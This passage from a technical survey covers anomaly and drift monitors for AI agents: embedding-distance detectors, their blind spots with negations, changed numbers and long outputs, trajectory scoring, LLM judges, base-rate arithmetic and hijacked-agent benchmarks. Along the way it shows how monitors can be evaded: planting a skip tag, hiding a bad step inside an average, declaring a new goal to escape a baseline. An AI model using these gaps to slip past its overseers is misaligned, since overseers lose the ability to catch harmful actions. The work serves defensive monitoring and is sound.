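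| Maxims rewritten as concrete tasks | 0.7928 | 74% |
| Three nearest examples instead of the centroid | 0.7935 | 74% |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.8352 | 77% |
| Ten more negative examples, based on test errors | 0.9232 | 84% |

The first version of Nautilus Compass used maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" as reference texts. People rarely write to a coding agent in maxims. They ask, for example, how to restructure a function, and that question is about equally far from every maxim, whether the request is sound or not. Rewriting the maxims as descriptions of tasks raised the AUROC by 0.29, more than any other change. All four changes together raised it by 0.42, which Wang's discussion wrongly attributes to this change alone.

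Replacing the centroid with the nearest examples made almost no difference. The 50 prompts of each kind form 2,500 pairs, and the new version ranked about two more of them correctly. Wang kept the nearest examples anyway, because the operator can see which ones caused an alert. Using the nearest examples helped much more with the two-job agent.

The multilingual model, bge-m3, helped mainly when a prompt and an example were in different languages. Its gain of 0.04 is uncertain because an AUROC of 0.79 from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.045. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both versions used the same prompts. Random scores should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but they gave 0.44 on these prompts.

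The last gain is not a fair measure of the detector. Before that step, the detector had missed 23 of the 50 bad prompts, apparently with no false alarms. The missed prompts shared a theme, the agent's memory system. Wang rephrased ten of them, added them to the negative examples, and tested the detector on the same 100 prompts again. Wang acknowledges the problem and calls 0.92 an in-set figure.

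Adding the test errors to the references also affects the comparison with simpler methods. A generic list of words for bad conduct, embedded with bge-m3, reached 0.75, and keyword matching without embeddings reached 0.62. Wang attributes the gap between 0.75 and 0.92 to the carefully written examples, but the gap was only half as large before the references included the test errors.

For a fairer test, Wang collected prompts from real coding sessions, had a Gemini model label them, and froze a balanced sample. Wang reports an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out data, but also writes that the held-out results are still to come. Nautilus Platform repeats the figure for release 1.1.0 without giving the size of the test set. It is also very close to the 0.8352 from the synthetic prompts, so it needs confirmation.

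Wang also tried a cross-encoder, a model that reads the prompt and an example together instead of embedding each separately. It raised the AUROC by only 0.0008 and increased the time per prompt from 0.16 to 5.9 seconds.

The alert had little effect on the models' replies. Wang gave 20 bad prompts to six models, with and without the alert, and had another model rate the replies from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance. Resistance to made-up claims about earlier agreements improved by 0.07. This was the only significant change among four measures, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the four tests. Refusal of destructive actions fell slightly, perhaps because the alert quotes the action it warns about.

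### Automatic messages in the same channel

About 80% of the false alerts in Wang's own sessions came from automated messages. Coding tools insert notifications, reminders and reports from background processes into the same channel as the user's prompts, and the detector scored them as if the user had typed them. A simple text filter removes these messages before scoring.

A monitor of an agent's outputs can have the same problem, since the software around an agent may write error notices or progress reports in the agent's name. If these messages enter a rolling baseline, they can also hide real anomalies. For example, if an agent's normal outputs have an average distance of 0.20 from the centroid and a standard deviation of 0.05, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 0.35. If one entry in ten is an automatic message at a distance of 0.80, the average rises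 to 0.26 and the standard deviation to 0.19. This raises the alarm level to 0.82, so an output at 0.70 no longer sets off the alarm.

If the monitor skips every message that begins with a certain tag, an attacker can avoid scoring by getting the agent to write that tag. It is safer for the software to record each message's origin when creating it. The operator can then give automatic messages their own baseline and still notice if they change.

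### Form, length and language

Wang's rewriting changed the maxims' content as well as their grammar. The maxims named no particular task, while the new examples mention specific ones, such as checking a live web address after a release. The same person wrote the examples and the test prompts, so some of the gain may come from vocabulary the two share.

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) provides cleaner evidence, because it uses rewrites that change the form of texts but are meant to keep their meaning. Frank and Afli had a language model rewrite texts from 32 datasets in eight ways, including paraphrase, a switch between formal and informal style, expansion, summary and translation. They then tested 16 embedding models on tasks such as classification and search. Scores on the English datasets fell by an average of 8.4 points, or 4.6 without the translations.

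Poor rewrites don't explain the drop. In 4,800 ratings of quality and fluency, people gave the rewrites an average of 4.1 out of 5 for quality, which included keeping the meaning. For most kinds of rewriting, this rating correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with how far the embedding moved, so even rewrites that people considered faithful moved it substantially. In three model families, the gap between original and rewritten texts stayed at around five points at most model sizes, although larger models did better with translation.

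An update that shortens an agent's replies could therefore set off a distance alarm even though the agent does the same work as before. The alarm would correctly detect a change in behaviour, but the operator may not care about that change. An agent that regularly writes in two languages may need a separate window for each, like the agent with two jobs.

The agent's own past outputs have an advantage over written references here because they already have its usual form. If an operator writes sample outputs for a cold start, the samples should match real outputs in length, language and layout.

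### Why opposite statements can be close neighbours

"I deleted the file" and "I did not delete the file" describe opposite events, but they have the same subject, action and object, and share three of their seven distinct words. "I removed that document" means nearly the same as the first sentence but shares only one of seven distinct words with it. If wording affects the embedding more than the word "not" does, the first sentence will be closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase.

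*Perceptual Reality Transformer* gives a short formal explanation. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) splits an embedding into a part u of length 1, which stands for the content and wording, and one more coordinate ε, which stands for the quality that the opposite statement reverses:

original = (u, ε), paraphrase = (u′, ε), opposite = (u, −ε)

With ρ for the dot product of u and u′, the opposite statement is closer to the original than the paraphrase is whenever

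2ε² < 1 − ρ

For example, with ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the original has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its opposite and 0.81 with its paraphrase. The last coordinate still separates the opposite from the paraphrase perfectly, so embeddings can contain the difference even when cosine distance gives it too little weight.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) used nine current general-purpose embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Across the models, similarity to the original ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase with eight of the models and tied with it on the ninth.

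That sentence is a harder case than most. In a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated as almost equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was 77% of the time. For pairs rated as roughly equivalent, with scores from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the paraphrase and the negation were about equally likely to be closer. When the other sentence was about something else, the negation was closer in 99% of cases. A drift monitor's task resembles this last comparison, because most of an agent's outputs are about different things, and adding a single "not" changes the embedding very little compared with that ordinary variation.

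Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working product that compared an instruction with a rewritten version and raised an alarm if the cosine distance was above 0.4. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the distance between the two versions was 0.04.

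A lower threshold would not have made the product work. Rewrites that changed the meaning had distances of up to 0.17, but faithful rewrites had distances of up to 0.13. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad rewrites judged correctly and the share of good rewrites judged correctly. Even the best threshold, chosen on the test data itself, gave a balanced accuracy of no more than 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

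Frias also separated the effects of wording and meaning. In naturally written examples, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful restatement shared 6%. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. But when Frias matched the two for word overlap, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. On these matched examples, the two best embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The tests were small, with ten pairs in each condition and labels from one person.

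Replacing the original embedding model with one of the two best did not fix the product. Balanced accuracy on the separate test set was 43%, because real rewrites differ in how much wording they change. A rule that also used the number of shared words reached 75% on one set of texts but only 53% on a set written in a separate session.

Two other remedies change the embedding. Cao gives more weight to the coordinates that respond to negation. This requires example sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains the embedding model on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Either might help an operator who is particularly worried about reversed statements. Cao warns that such retraining can make a model worse at recognising topics, which a drift monitor also needs to do.

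### Changed numbers and weakened rules

Changing a number or a name may be a more common way to reverse a fact than negating it. *MOLDCAST* (2026) collects pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences, from before and after an edit, where one supports a claim and the other refutes it. The edit changed a number in 61% of the test queries, changed a name in 21%, and added or removed a negation in only 1%.

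Embedding models handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions with two answers each that differ only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers give an investor a stake of 20% or 5%. Across thirteen models, the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer's embedding 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%.

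The small MiniLM-L6 model, which the sleeper-agent experiment used, scored between 49% and 53% in every number format. Embedding models built from large language models did better on some formats. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 71% when the answers contained the word "percentage", but only 52% on four-digit whole numbers. This task tests whether a model's embeddings reflect that 20 is more than 15. That is harder than giving the two numbers different embeddings, which a model could still do even if it failed the task.

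Frias's test is closer to what a monitor does, and its results are worse. On the separate test set, the AUROC was 0.07 for changed quantities and units, 0.13 for weakened obligations such as "should" in place of "must", and 0.44 for negation. The first two values are so far below 0.5 that the altered instructions usually looked closer to the original than the faithful rewrites did.

If a refund agent pays 5,000 dollars instead of 50, the embedding distance may barely change. Ordinary code can extract the amount and compare it with the agent's usual range, which is exact and takes less computation than an embedding. The same applies to dates, account numbers and file names.

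### Long outputs

The longer a text is, the less a small change moves its embedding. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to the phrase "may be available" in a sentence of about 45 words on research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), which tests whether models move negated sentences further than slightly altered ones, also found that its method detected less as sentences grew longer.

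Where the change occurs in a text matters too. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026), the first part of a long document dominated its embedding, and information in later parts became almost impossible to find by search. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) traces this preference to how developers train embedding models. *PosIR* (2026) finds that the preference varies by model, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B favouring the start of a document and NV-Embed-v2 the end.

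If an agent opens every reply with the same summary, an embedding model that gives more weight to the start of a text could produce almost the same score when the agent adds a final paragraph asking for a password. The operator can split long outputs into paragraphs, score how much each differs from past paragraphs, and use the highest score. This creates more chances for a false alarm. If each paragraph in a normal 20-paragraph output has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 18% of such outputs will trigger an alarm. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each past output, not the scores of single paragraphs.

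### Choosing an embedding model

Benchmark rankings are a weak guide to these differences, since they mostly measure how well models recognise topics. An operator can learn more from a few dozen of the agent's own outputs. For each output, the operator writes harmless variants (a paraphrase, a shorter version, a longer one) and harmful ones (a changed amount, a dropped condition, a reversed statement), then measures each variant's distance from the original.

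Some of the harmful variants should share as many words with the original as the harmless ones do. Otherwise the test mostly measures how much the wording changed. Frias's failed repair is also a reason to have someone else write a second set. If no embedding model separates the harmful variants from the harmless ones, the distance can only detect changes of subject and style, and other checks have to cover the rest.

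A threshold set for one embedding model doesn't work for another. Cao found that many models give unrelated sentences a similarity between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 models give them one between 0.6 and 1. With an E5 model, the distance between two unrelated sentences is at most about 0.4, so Zeph's fixed threshold of 0.35 would hardly ever raise an alarm. A z-score avoids this problem.

### Counting features of style

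Some changes in behaviour are visible without embeddings. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding agents keep their usual manner in long sessions. They collected 57 real sessions with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, copied the state of each session at several points, and asked each copy a question, such as what its favourite programming language is. They discarded the copies afterwards, so the questions could not affect the sessions. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

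After the filler, one model answered that it had no preferences. After the real session, it chose Python. Ding and colleagues describe each answer by six features that a short program can count:

- hedging phrases per 100 characters, such as "as an AI"
- expressive phrases per 100 characters, such as "I love"
- whether the answer commits to a named thing, such as Python or chess
- the number of long dashes
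- the number of paragraph breaks
- the logarithm of the length.

The combination of features along which 600 answers varied most accounted for 35% of the variation. The answers at one end of it were also the ones that a language-model judge had rated least like the usual assistant.

Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler, on a scale from 0 to 3. A later test of newer models found a gap of 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but five judges did not agree on its direction. Counts avoid this problem because the same text always gives the same numbers.

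The change was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through the session, and then declined slightly. Coding tools automatically summarise a session's history to save space, but this did not reset the change. A baseline taken from the start of the same session could therefore include much of the change, and a rolling baseline would soon contain only affected outputs. To detect the change, the operator has to compare the agent's outputs with answers from fresh sessions.

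Six features also need far less history than an embedding. Mahalanobis distance requires estimating 21 variances and covariances for six features, and 73,920 for a 384-number embedding. Seven outputs can be enough to compute the distance for six features, although a few dozen would give a more reliable result. If a feature never varies in the window, as may happen with the yes-or-no one, the operator has to leave it out or use shrinkage.

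The phrase lists limit what such a monitor can find. Ding and colleagues made theirs for questions about preferences and experiences, and a refund agent would need others, perhaps for apologies, promises and refusals. A count of "not" would include "I did not delete the file" but miss "I kept the file". A change can also appear in one feature but not another. In a test where the agent had to reply with a single command, several models wrote far longer replies after the real session, in the strongest cases at least ten times as long, but still passed the automatic format check, so only the length revealed the change.

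An alarm from such features is easier to investigate than one from an embedding. The operator can't tell from a distance of 0.3 what has changed, but knows what to look for in the text if the alarm shows that replies have doubled in length and no longer contain any hedging.

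## Trajectory Guard: why averaging a task's steps hides a bad one

An agent may take ten or twenty steps to finish a task, and one wrong step can spoil the result. A monitor can score each step separately, or combine the steps and score the whole run once. The easiest way to combine them is to average their embeddings. Advani (2026) found in *Trajectory Guard* that averaging works poorly, and built a detector that also uses the task and the order of the steps.

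Trajectory Guard checks plans, which are lists of the actions an agent takes for a task. It learns from good plans for many different tasks, not from one agent's history. But anyone monitoring a single agent also has to decide how to combine a task's steps.

The plans come from two public collections. In Galileo, the steps are short English commands for fields such as banking and telecoms, while in AgentAlign they are tool calls in a computer-readable format. Advani trained the detector on 5,752 good plans, then tested it on 1,000 other good plans and 836 bad ones, made by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good plans. One good plan checked roaming charges, added international calling, upgraded a phone and moved a landline number. The altered version also searched for new applications to download and checked for scheduled tower maintenance.

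### Three detectors on averaged embeddings

Advani first averaged the step embeddings of each plan and gave the averages to three standard detectors. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, usually with a larger error if the input is unlike the training data. Another was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data. The third was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest.

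The results use the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Good plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | about 8% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | about 73% |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | about 78% |
| Flagging every plan | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 100% |

The last row and the last column follow from the number of plans of each kind. Altered plans make up 46% of the test set, so a detector that flags plans at random has a precision of about 0.46. The support vector machine and the isolation forest are no more precise than that, and they flag good plans at least as often as altered ones.

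The VAE is more useful than its F1 score suggests. It caught 57% of the altered plans and flagged only about 8% of the good ones, so the averages still contained some information about the wrong steps. F1 doesn't count the good plans that a detector correctly passes, so flagging every plan scores almost as well.

### How much an average hides

Suppose nine steps of a run have the same embedding e, and the tenth has an embedding f at a right angle to it. The average is (9e + f) / 10, and its cosine distance from e is

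1 − 9 / √(9² + 1²) = 0.006

The tenth step itself is at a distance of 1. In a run of n steps with one such odd step, the average is at a distance of approximately 1 / (2(n − 1)²), so doubling the length of a long run cuts that distance to about a quarter.

A monitor can also measure each step's distance first and then combine the distances. This table compares the options for a run with one odd step. A run with no odd steps would score 0 in every row.

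| What the monitor uses | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the average embedding | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Average of the step distances | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average of the three highest step distances | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Highest step distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The small shift that one odd step causes in a run's average embedding is hard to detect because the averages of normal runs also vary. In a run of n steps, the shift is proportional to 1/n. If normal steps vary independently, the spread of normal averages shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the odd step becomes harder to detect as runs get longer. Runs on different subjects also have different averages, and extra steps don't reduce that difference.

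### Scoring each step

Scoring a task by its highest step score, instead of the average, keeps normal steps from hiding a bad one. But more steps mean more chances of a false alarm, as with the paragraphs of a long output, so the operator should set the threshold using past runs of similar length.

Naagarajan and Streif's detector for failed runs measures distances between the agent's internal activations and scores each run by its highest step score. On most of their datasets, though, another way of combining the step scores worked better. An operator could also try averaging the three highest scores, because a single odd step may be harmless, but several in one run are less likely to be a coincidence.

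Step scores also help a reviewer find which step went wrong. Wadhwa and Nath (2026), in *TripletAD*, trained a small network on embeddings of single steps and tested it on failed agent runs. The network took 0.17 milliseconds per step and found the faulty step more often than six other trained detectors. Its accuracy matched or exceeded published figures for leading language models. However, training it requires labelled examples of faulty steps, which most operators don't have.

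Claims about finding the faulty step also need a simple baseline for comparison. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because in most failed runs the agent gave up and the label marks the step where it did. For the few failures where a replay could confirm which step had made the goal unreachable, the rule was about as accurate as guessing.

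*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) standardises each step's anomaly score with the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the same run. A z-score within a group of n values can't exceed √(n − 1). In the ten-step example, this limit is 3, which is exactly the odd step's z-score, so an alarm set above 3 could never go off. Every run also has a highest-scoring step, even if nothing went wrong. Such scores can rank the steps of a failed run, but they can't determine whether a run failed.

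The same method gives extra weight to a step that scores higher than the step that called it. This should help locate the source when one agent's error spreads to others, because the later steps may all look abnormal, but the score rises sharply where the error began.

### Comparing a plan with its task

An output can be unusual just because the request was unusual. If a customer asks a refund agent about import duties, a correct answer will lie far from the agent's past answers. A wrong output can also be close to past ones, as when the agent sends a standard refund message to a customer who asked to close an account. Comparing the output with the request can help in both cases.

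In a second attempt, Advani retrained the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 so that each task's embedding was closer to the embedding of its own plan than to those of other tasks' plans. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but training on one format of plan, such as English commands, could make results worse on the other format.

An operator could try a simpler version without retraining, by measuring the distance between each output and its request and standardising it against the distances of past pairs. An output can match its request and still be unsafe, because a harmful plan matches a harmful request. Commands hidden in a web page are easier to catch this way, since the user didn't ask for them.

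*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the bank Barclays, is a framework for supervising agents. It takes the task into account more coarsely, by keeping a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. The baselines record how often each kind of event and each tool occurs, and in what sequence, but contain no embeddings. MI9 compares recent behaviour with the baseline using Jensen–Shannon divergence, and uses a rank-based statistical test for quantities such as response times.

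In one example, a trading agent's goal remains portfolio optimisation, but the size of its trades keeps deviating from the baseline for that goal. MI9 then increases monitoring and limits trade sizes until a person has reviewed the change. Different trades might be legitimate if the goal had changed.

This could let an agent escape its old baseline by declaring a new goal, so MI9 checks a declared change against the agent's behaviour and outside information before adopting a new baseline. Each goal also has its own cold start, but MI9 starts from a similar goal's baseline if one exists.

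Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 scenarios. Language models wrote those scenarios and graded the results, and the figure covers all six parts of the framework, so it gives little evidence about the goal baselines.

### Using the order of the steps

An agent that sends a refund and then checks the customer's identity performs the same steps as one that checks first. If the monitor embeds each step separately, both runs have the same average embedding and the same highest step score. The monitor has to use the order of the steps to distinguish them.

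The final version of Trajectory Guard does this with a recurrent network, which reads the steps one after another and updates a list of 128 numbers each time. A second network tries to rebuild the sequence of steps from the final list. A third turns the task into 128 numbers as well, so that the detector can compare the task with the plan. Training minimises

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

L_rebuild is the average squared error of the rebuilt steps. L_match compares the task's distance from its own plan with its distance from another task's plan:

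L_match = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1)

This is 0 once the other plan is at least 1 further away than the right one. Training needs only good plans, because plans for other tasks serve as the wrong answers. But Advani also used altered plans to set the alarm threshold, and GPT-5 produced these in the same way as those in the test.

On a balanced validation set, the detector had an F1 score of 0.82 with matching alone, 0.75 with rebuilding alone and 0.92 with both. It also reached 0.92 on the test set.

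This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. The version with matching alone also reads the steps in sequence, so the rise from 0.82 to 0.92 shows the benefit of adding the rebuilding error, which responds to unfamiliar steps as well as to an unfamiliar order. GPT-5 was also told to insert wrong steps rather than rearrange correct ones. Reordering the steps of good plans would be a more informative test.

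Inserting steps makes a plan longer, which may have made the test easier. On Naagarajan and Streif's main data, step count alone detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.551 for their text score. Advani doesn't report a result for a detector that uses only length, so it is unclear how much of the 0.92 comes from length.

Trajectory Guard also has a milder form of the dilution problem. It represents every plan with only 128 numbers, regardless of length. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to this limit, which makes long but valid plans harder to rebuild.

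*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a method that scores individual steps and takes their order into account. The method learns how successful runs normally proceed, then scores each step of a failed run by how far it departs from that pattern. It can report either the k highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold calibrated on normal runs. The threshold is better for continuous monitoring, because the top-k option would also flag k steps in every healthy run.

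### Labels, results and written reasoning

The plans in Advani's experiment list actions but not their results. *TrajAD* (2026), by contrast, defines a run as the user's instruction followed by the agent's thought, its action and the result at each step. Some actions look wrong only in light of an earlier result. For example, sending a refund is normal for a refund agent, but not right after the order system has reported that the order doesn't exist.

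By contrast, the optional drift detector in *SNAGLINE*, a Python package, embeds only labels for the type of action, the tool and the error, never the content of a message. An operator can use it without giving the monitor access to customers' data. However, a search for opening hours and a search for passwords have the same labels if they use the same tool, so the detector can't tell them apart.

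The detector compares the centroid of the current run with a fixed centroid from a healthy run, so dilution affects it too. By default, it starts after ten steps and treats distances up to 0.3 as noise. If the usual steps all share one embedding and the new steps' embeddings are at a right angle to it, the new steps have to make up about half of the run before the distance reaches 0.3. The detector can detect a change in the overall mix of activity, but it will miss a single bad step. SNAGLINE's published accuracy results cover ten kinds of alarm, but not this one.

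One of the package's simpler detectors covers loops, which distance scores handle badly. When an agent repeats itself, its outputs stay close to its recent ones and its distance score falls. SNAGLINE instead counts identical actions and raises an alarm when the same one occurs three times within 12 steps.

A monitor could also embed the agent's written reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give the example of a lending agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but for different reasons than before. A monitor that tracks only the approval rate would miss this change, even though the new reasons might be easier for a dishonest applicant to exploit.

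Their method joins the reasoning steps from one use of the agent into a single text and embeds it. It then measures the cosine distance between the centroid of the latest 100 embeddings and a fixed centroid from validation runs. For the riskiest agents, the fixed centroid must come from at least 500 texts, and people must check at least a tenth of them.

To set the threshold, the method repeatedly draws 500 texts and 100 texts at random from the validation set and measures the distance between the two centroids. The group sizes have to match those in operation. For an unchanged agent, the expected distance is roughly proportional to

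1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

If an operator splits the 500 texts into two halves instead, the corresponding value is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. An unchanged agent's usual distance is then about 50% larger than the distances used to set the threshold. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this mistake produced alarms for unchanged agents about 90% of the time, compared with a target of 5%.

With matching sizes, the monitor flagged all seven changed agents in the simulation and none of the ten unchanged ones. The simulation used a large artificial change and random vectors in place of embeddings, so it tests the statistics but not whether a real agent's written reasoning changes when its behaviour does.

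This method joins many steps into one text, then averages the embeddings of 100 such texts. For the riskiest agents, the threshold was about 0.02. If there were no ordinary variation, 17 of the 100 embeddings would have to be at a right angle to the rest to reach that threshold. Fewer would be enough in practice, because ordinary variation alone brought unchanged agents to between 60% and 90% of their thresholds. Even so, one bad run would go unnoticed.

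Narayanan and Nagaraj also point out that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. A large shift in the reasoning deserves a review, but the model may have changed even if its written reasoning stays stable.

### Asking a language model instead

A more direct approach is to give another language model the task and the plan and ask whether the plan makes sense. Advani compared four such judges with Trajectory Guard on the same altered plans. The share of good plans flagged can again be calculated from the precision and recall.

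| Method | F1 | Recall | Good plans flagged | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.98 | about 6% | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.97 | about 10% | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | 0.94 | about 23% | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.82 | about 17% | 892 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.91 | about 5% | 32 ms |

The best judge was slightly more accurate than Trajectory Guard, although it had no training on these plans and received only a short general instruction. Three of the judges date from 2024 and DeepSeek's from 2025, so current models would probably do better. Every method in the table would have lower precision in normal operation, where far fewer than 46% of plans are bad.

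Trajectory Guard's speed matters most if the agent has to wait for approval before it acts. The detector takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary one. The judges are fast enough for a monitor that works in the background, as Zeph's guard does. At 0.6 seconds per plan, a judge can check a thousand plans in ten minutes, and the cost of running it is likely to matter more than the delay.

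Advani also ran tests on two outside collections, one of 3,802 failures from a security benchmark and one of 184 failures from teams of agents. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of the first and 92% of the second, while DeepSeek's model caught 90% and 100%. Neither collection contained any good runs, so a detector that flags everything would have caught 100% of both.

Judges did much worse at recognising agents that had quietly given up. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B whether customer-service runs had succeeded, and it labelled 99% of them failures. Even when they used the probability the model assigned to its verdict, the AUROC was only 0.433. Success in these runs depended on the final state of a database, not on the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif also mention a separate study in which no combination of five judges and five prompting methods exceeded 0.65 on a similar task.

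A judge can spot a step that doesn't belong in a plan by reading the text, but may miss a database change that should have been made and wasn't. *TrajAD* adds that a generally capable model isn't automatically good at checking a process. An operator should therefore test a judge on the kind of failure it should catch, and give it the results of the tool calls where possible.

### Google's layered monitor

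The operator can save money by having a language model read only the suspicious runs. Google does this in Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for agents on its own platform. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported the announcement in April 2026. The service was still in private preview in December.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models first scan the logs for unusual sessions. A language model then examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdict. The third layer looks at individual tool calls and their parameters. According to Google Cloud's software reference, a finding includes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the whole session.

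Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an agent with a tool that lists a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule, and the pattern becomes clear only from the session as a whole. Because the calls closely resemble one another, the average embedding and the highest step distance could both be normal.

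Google has since added a detector for sessions that waste tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. A sharp rise in token use can trigger a review, in which Google's Gemini model checks whether the agent is doing legitimate work. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on simulated reviews of legal documents. The detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms for demanding but legitimate work.

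Like Zeph's guard, these checks can't block an action, because they run about two minutes behind the conversation. The service also requires logs of full prompts and responses, which some operators may not want to keep.

A distance score could serve as the first layer of a similar monitor. If it flags 5% of 10,000 daily sessions, the judge reads 500. The judge can dismiss false alarms, but it never receives the sessions that the first layer does not flag. If the first layer flags 80% of the bad sessions and the judge recognises 90% of those, the monitor catches 72% of the bad sessions. The operator should therefore set the distance threshold lower than for a monitor that sends its alarms straight to a person.

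## Tests on hijacked agents: rare events, new tools and false alarms

Whether a person or a language model reviews the alarms, the review is worthwhile only if a fair share of them are real. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a day, one in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 bad outputs and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 normal ones, so about 8% of the roughly 109 alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about nine hours a day to review them.

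If π is the share of bad outputs, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The same monitor looks excellent or useless depending on π:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

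If one output in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. The rule that flags an output only if it is further away than every past one would need about 1,100 past outputs to reach that rate. A threshold that high would probably also lower recall.

False alarms are less of a problem for a monitor that looks for lasting drift. If a faulty update spoils 5% of the agent's outputs, the number of alarms rises from about 100 a day to about 545. The operator can see this in the daily count without reading any alarms, at least until a rolling baseline adjusts to the faulty outputs.

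### What happens when attacks are rare

Published tests contain a far higher share of bad examples than most operators will see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents, including Trajectory Guard's. In test sets with both normal and bad examples, 16% to 86% of the examples were bad, and no evaluation varied that share.

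Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on hijacked agents, which are agents that follow instructions someone has planted in the material they read, such as an email or a web page. Most of their detectors learn from labelled examples of hijacked and normal runs. A monitor that compares an agent with its own past has no such labels, so these results apply to it only by analogy. The base-rate arithmetic applies directly, because it works for any recall and false-alarm rate, but the recall figures don't, because a detector trained on hijacked runs can learn which differences matter, while a distance score treats all unusual outputs alike.

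The training data come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Rath's paper of almost the same name. It contains 12,536 artificial runs of 3 to 11 steps, written by a Llama model, in which agents handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. In 5,536 runs the agent is hijacked, and in 1,500 it reads a planted instruction but refuses to follow it. Another 4,000 runs are ordinary, and the remaining 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless runs with suspicious-looking content, such as a genuine request to forward a document to the company's audit address.

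Two of the detectors are content-blind. They see tool names, the number of arguments and the length of each reply, but none of the text. One is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. Its features are ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of steps, and how often the agent called each tool. The other is a recurrent network that reads the tool names in order and uses the same ten measures.

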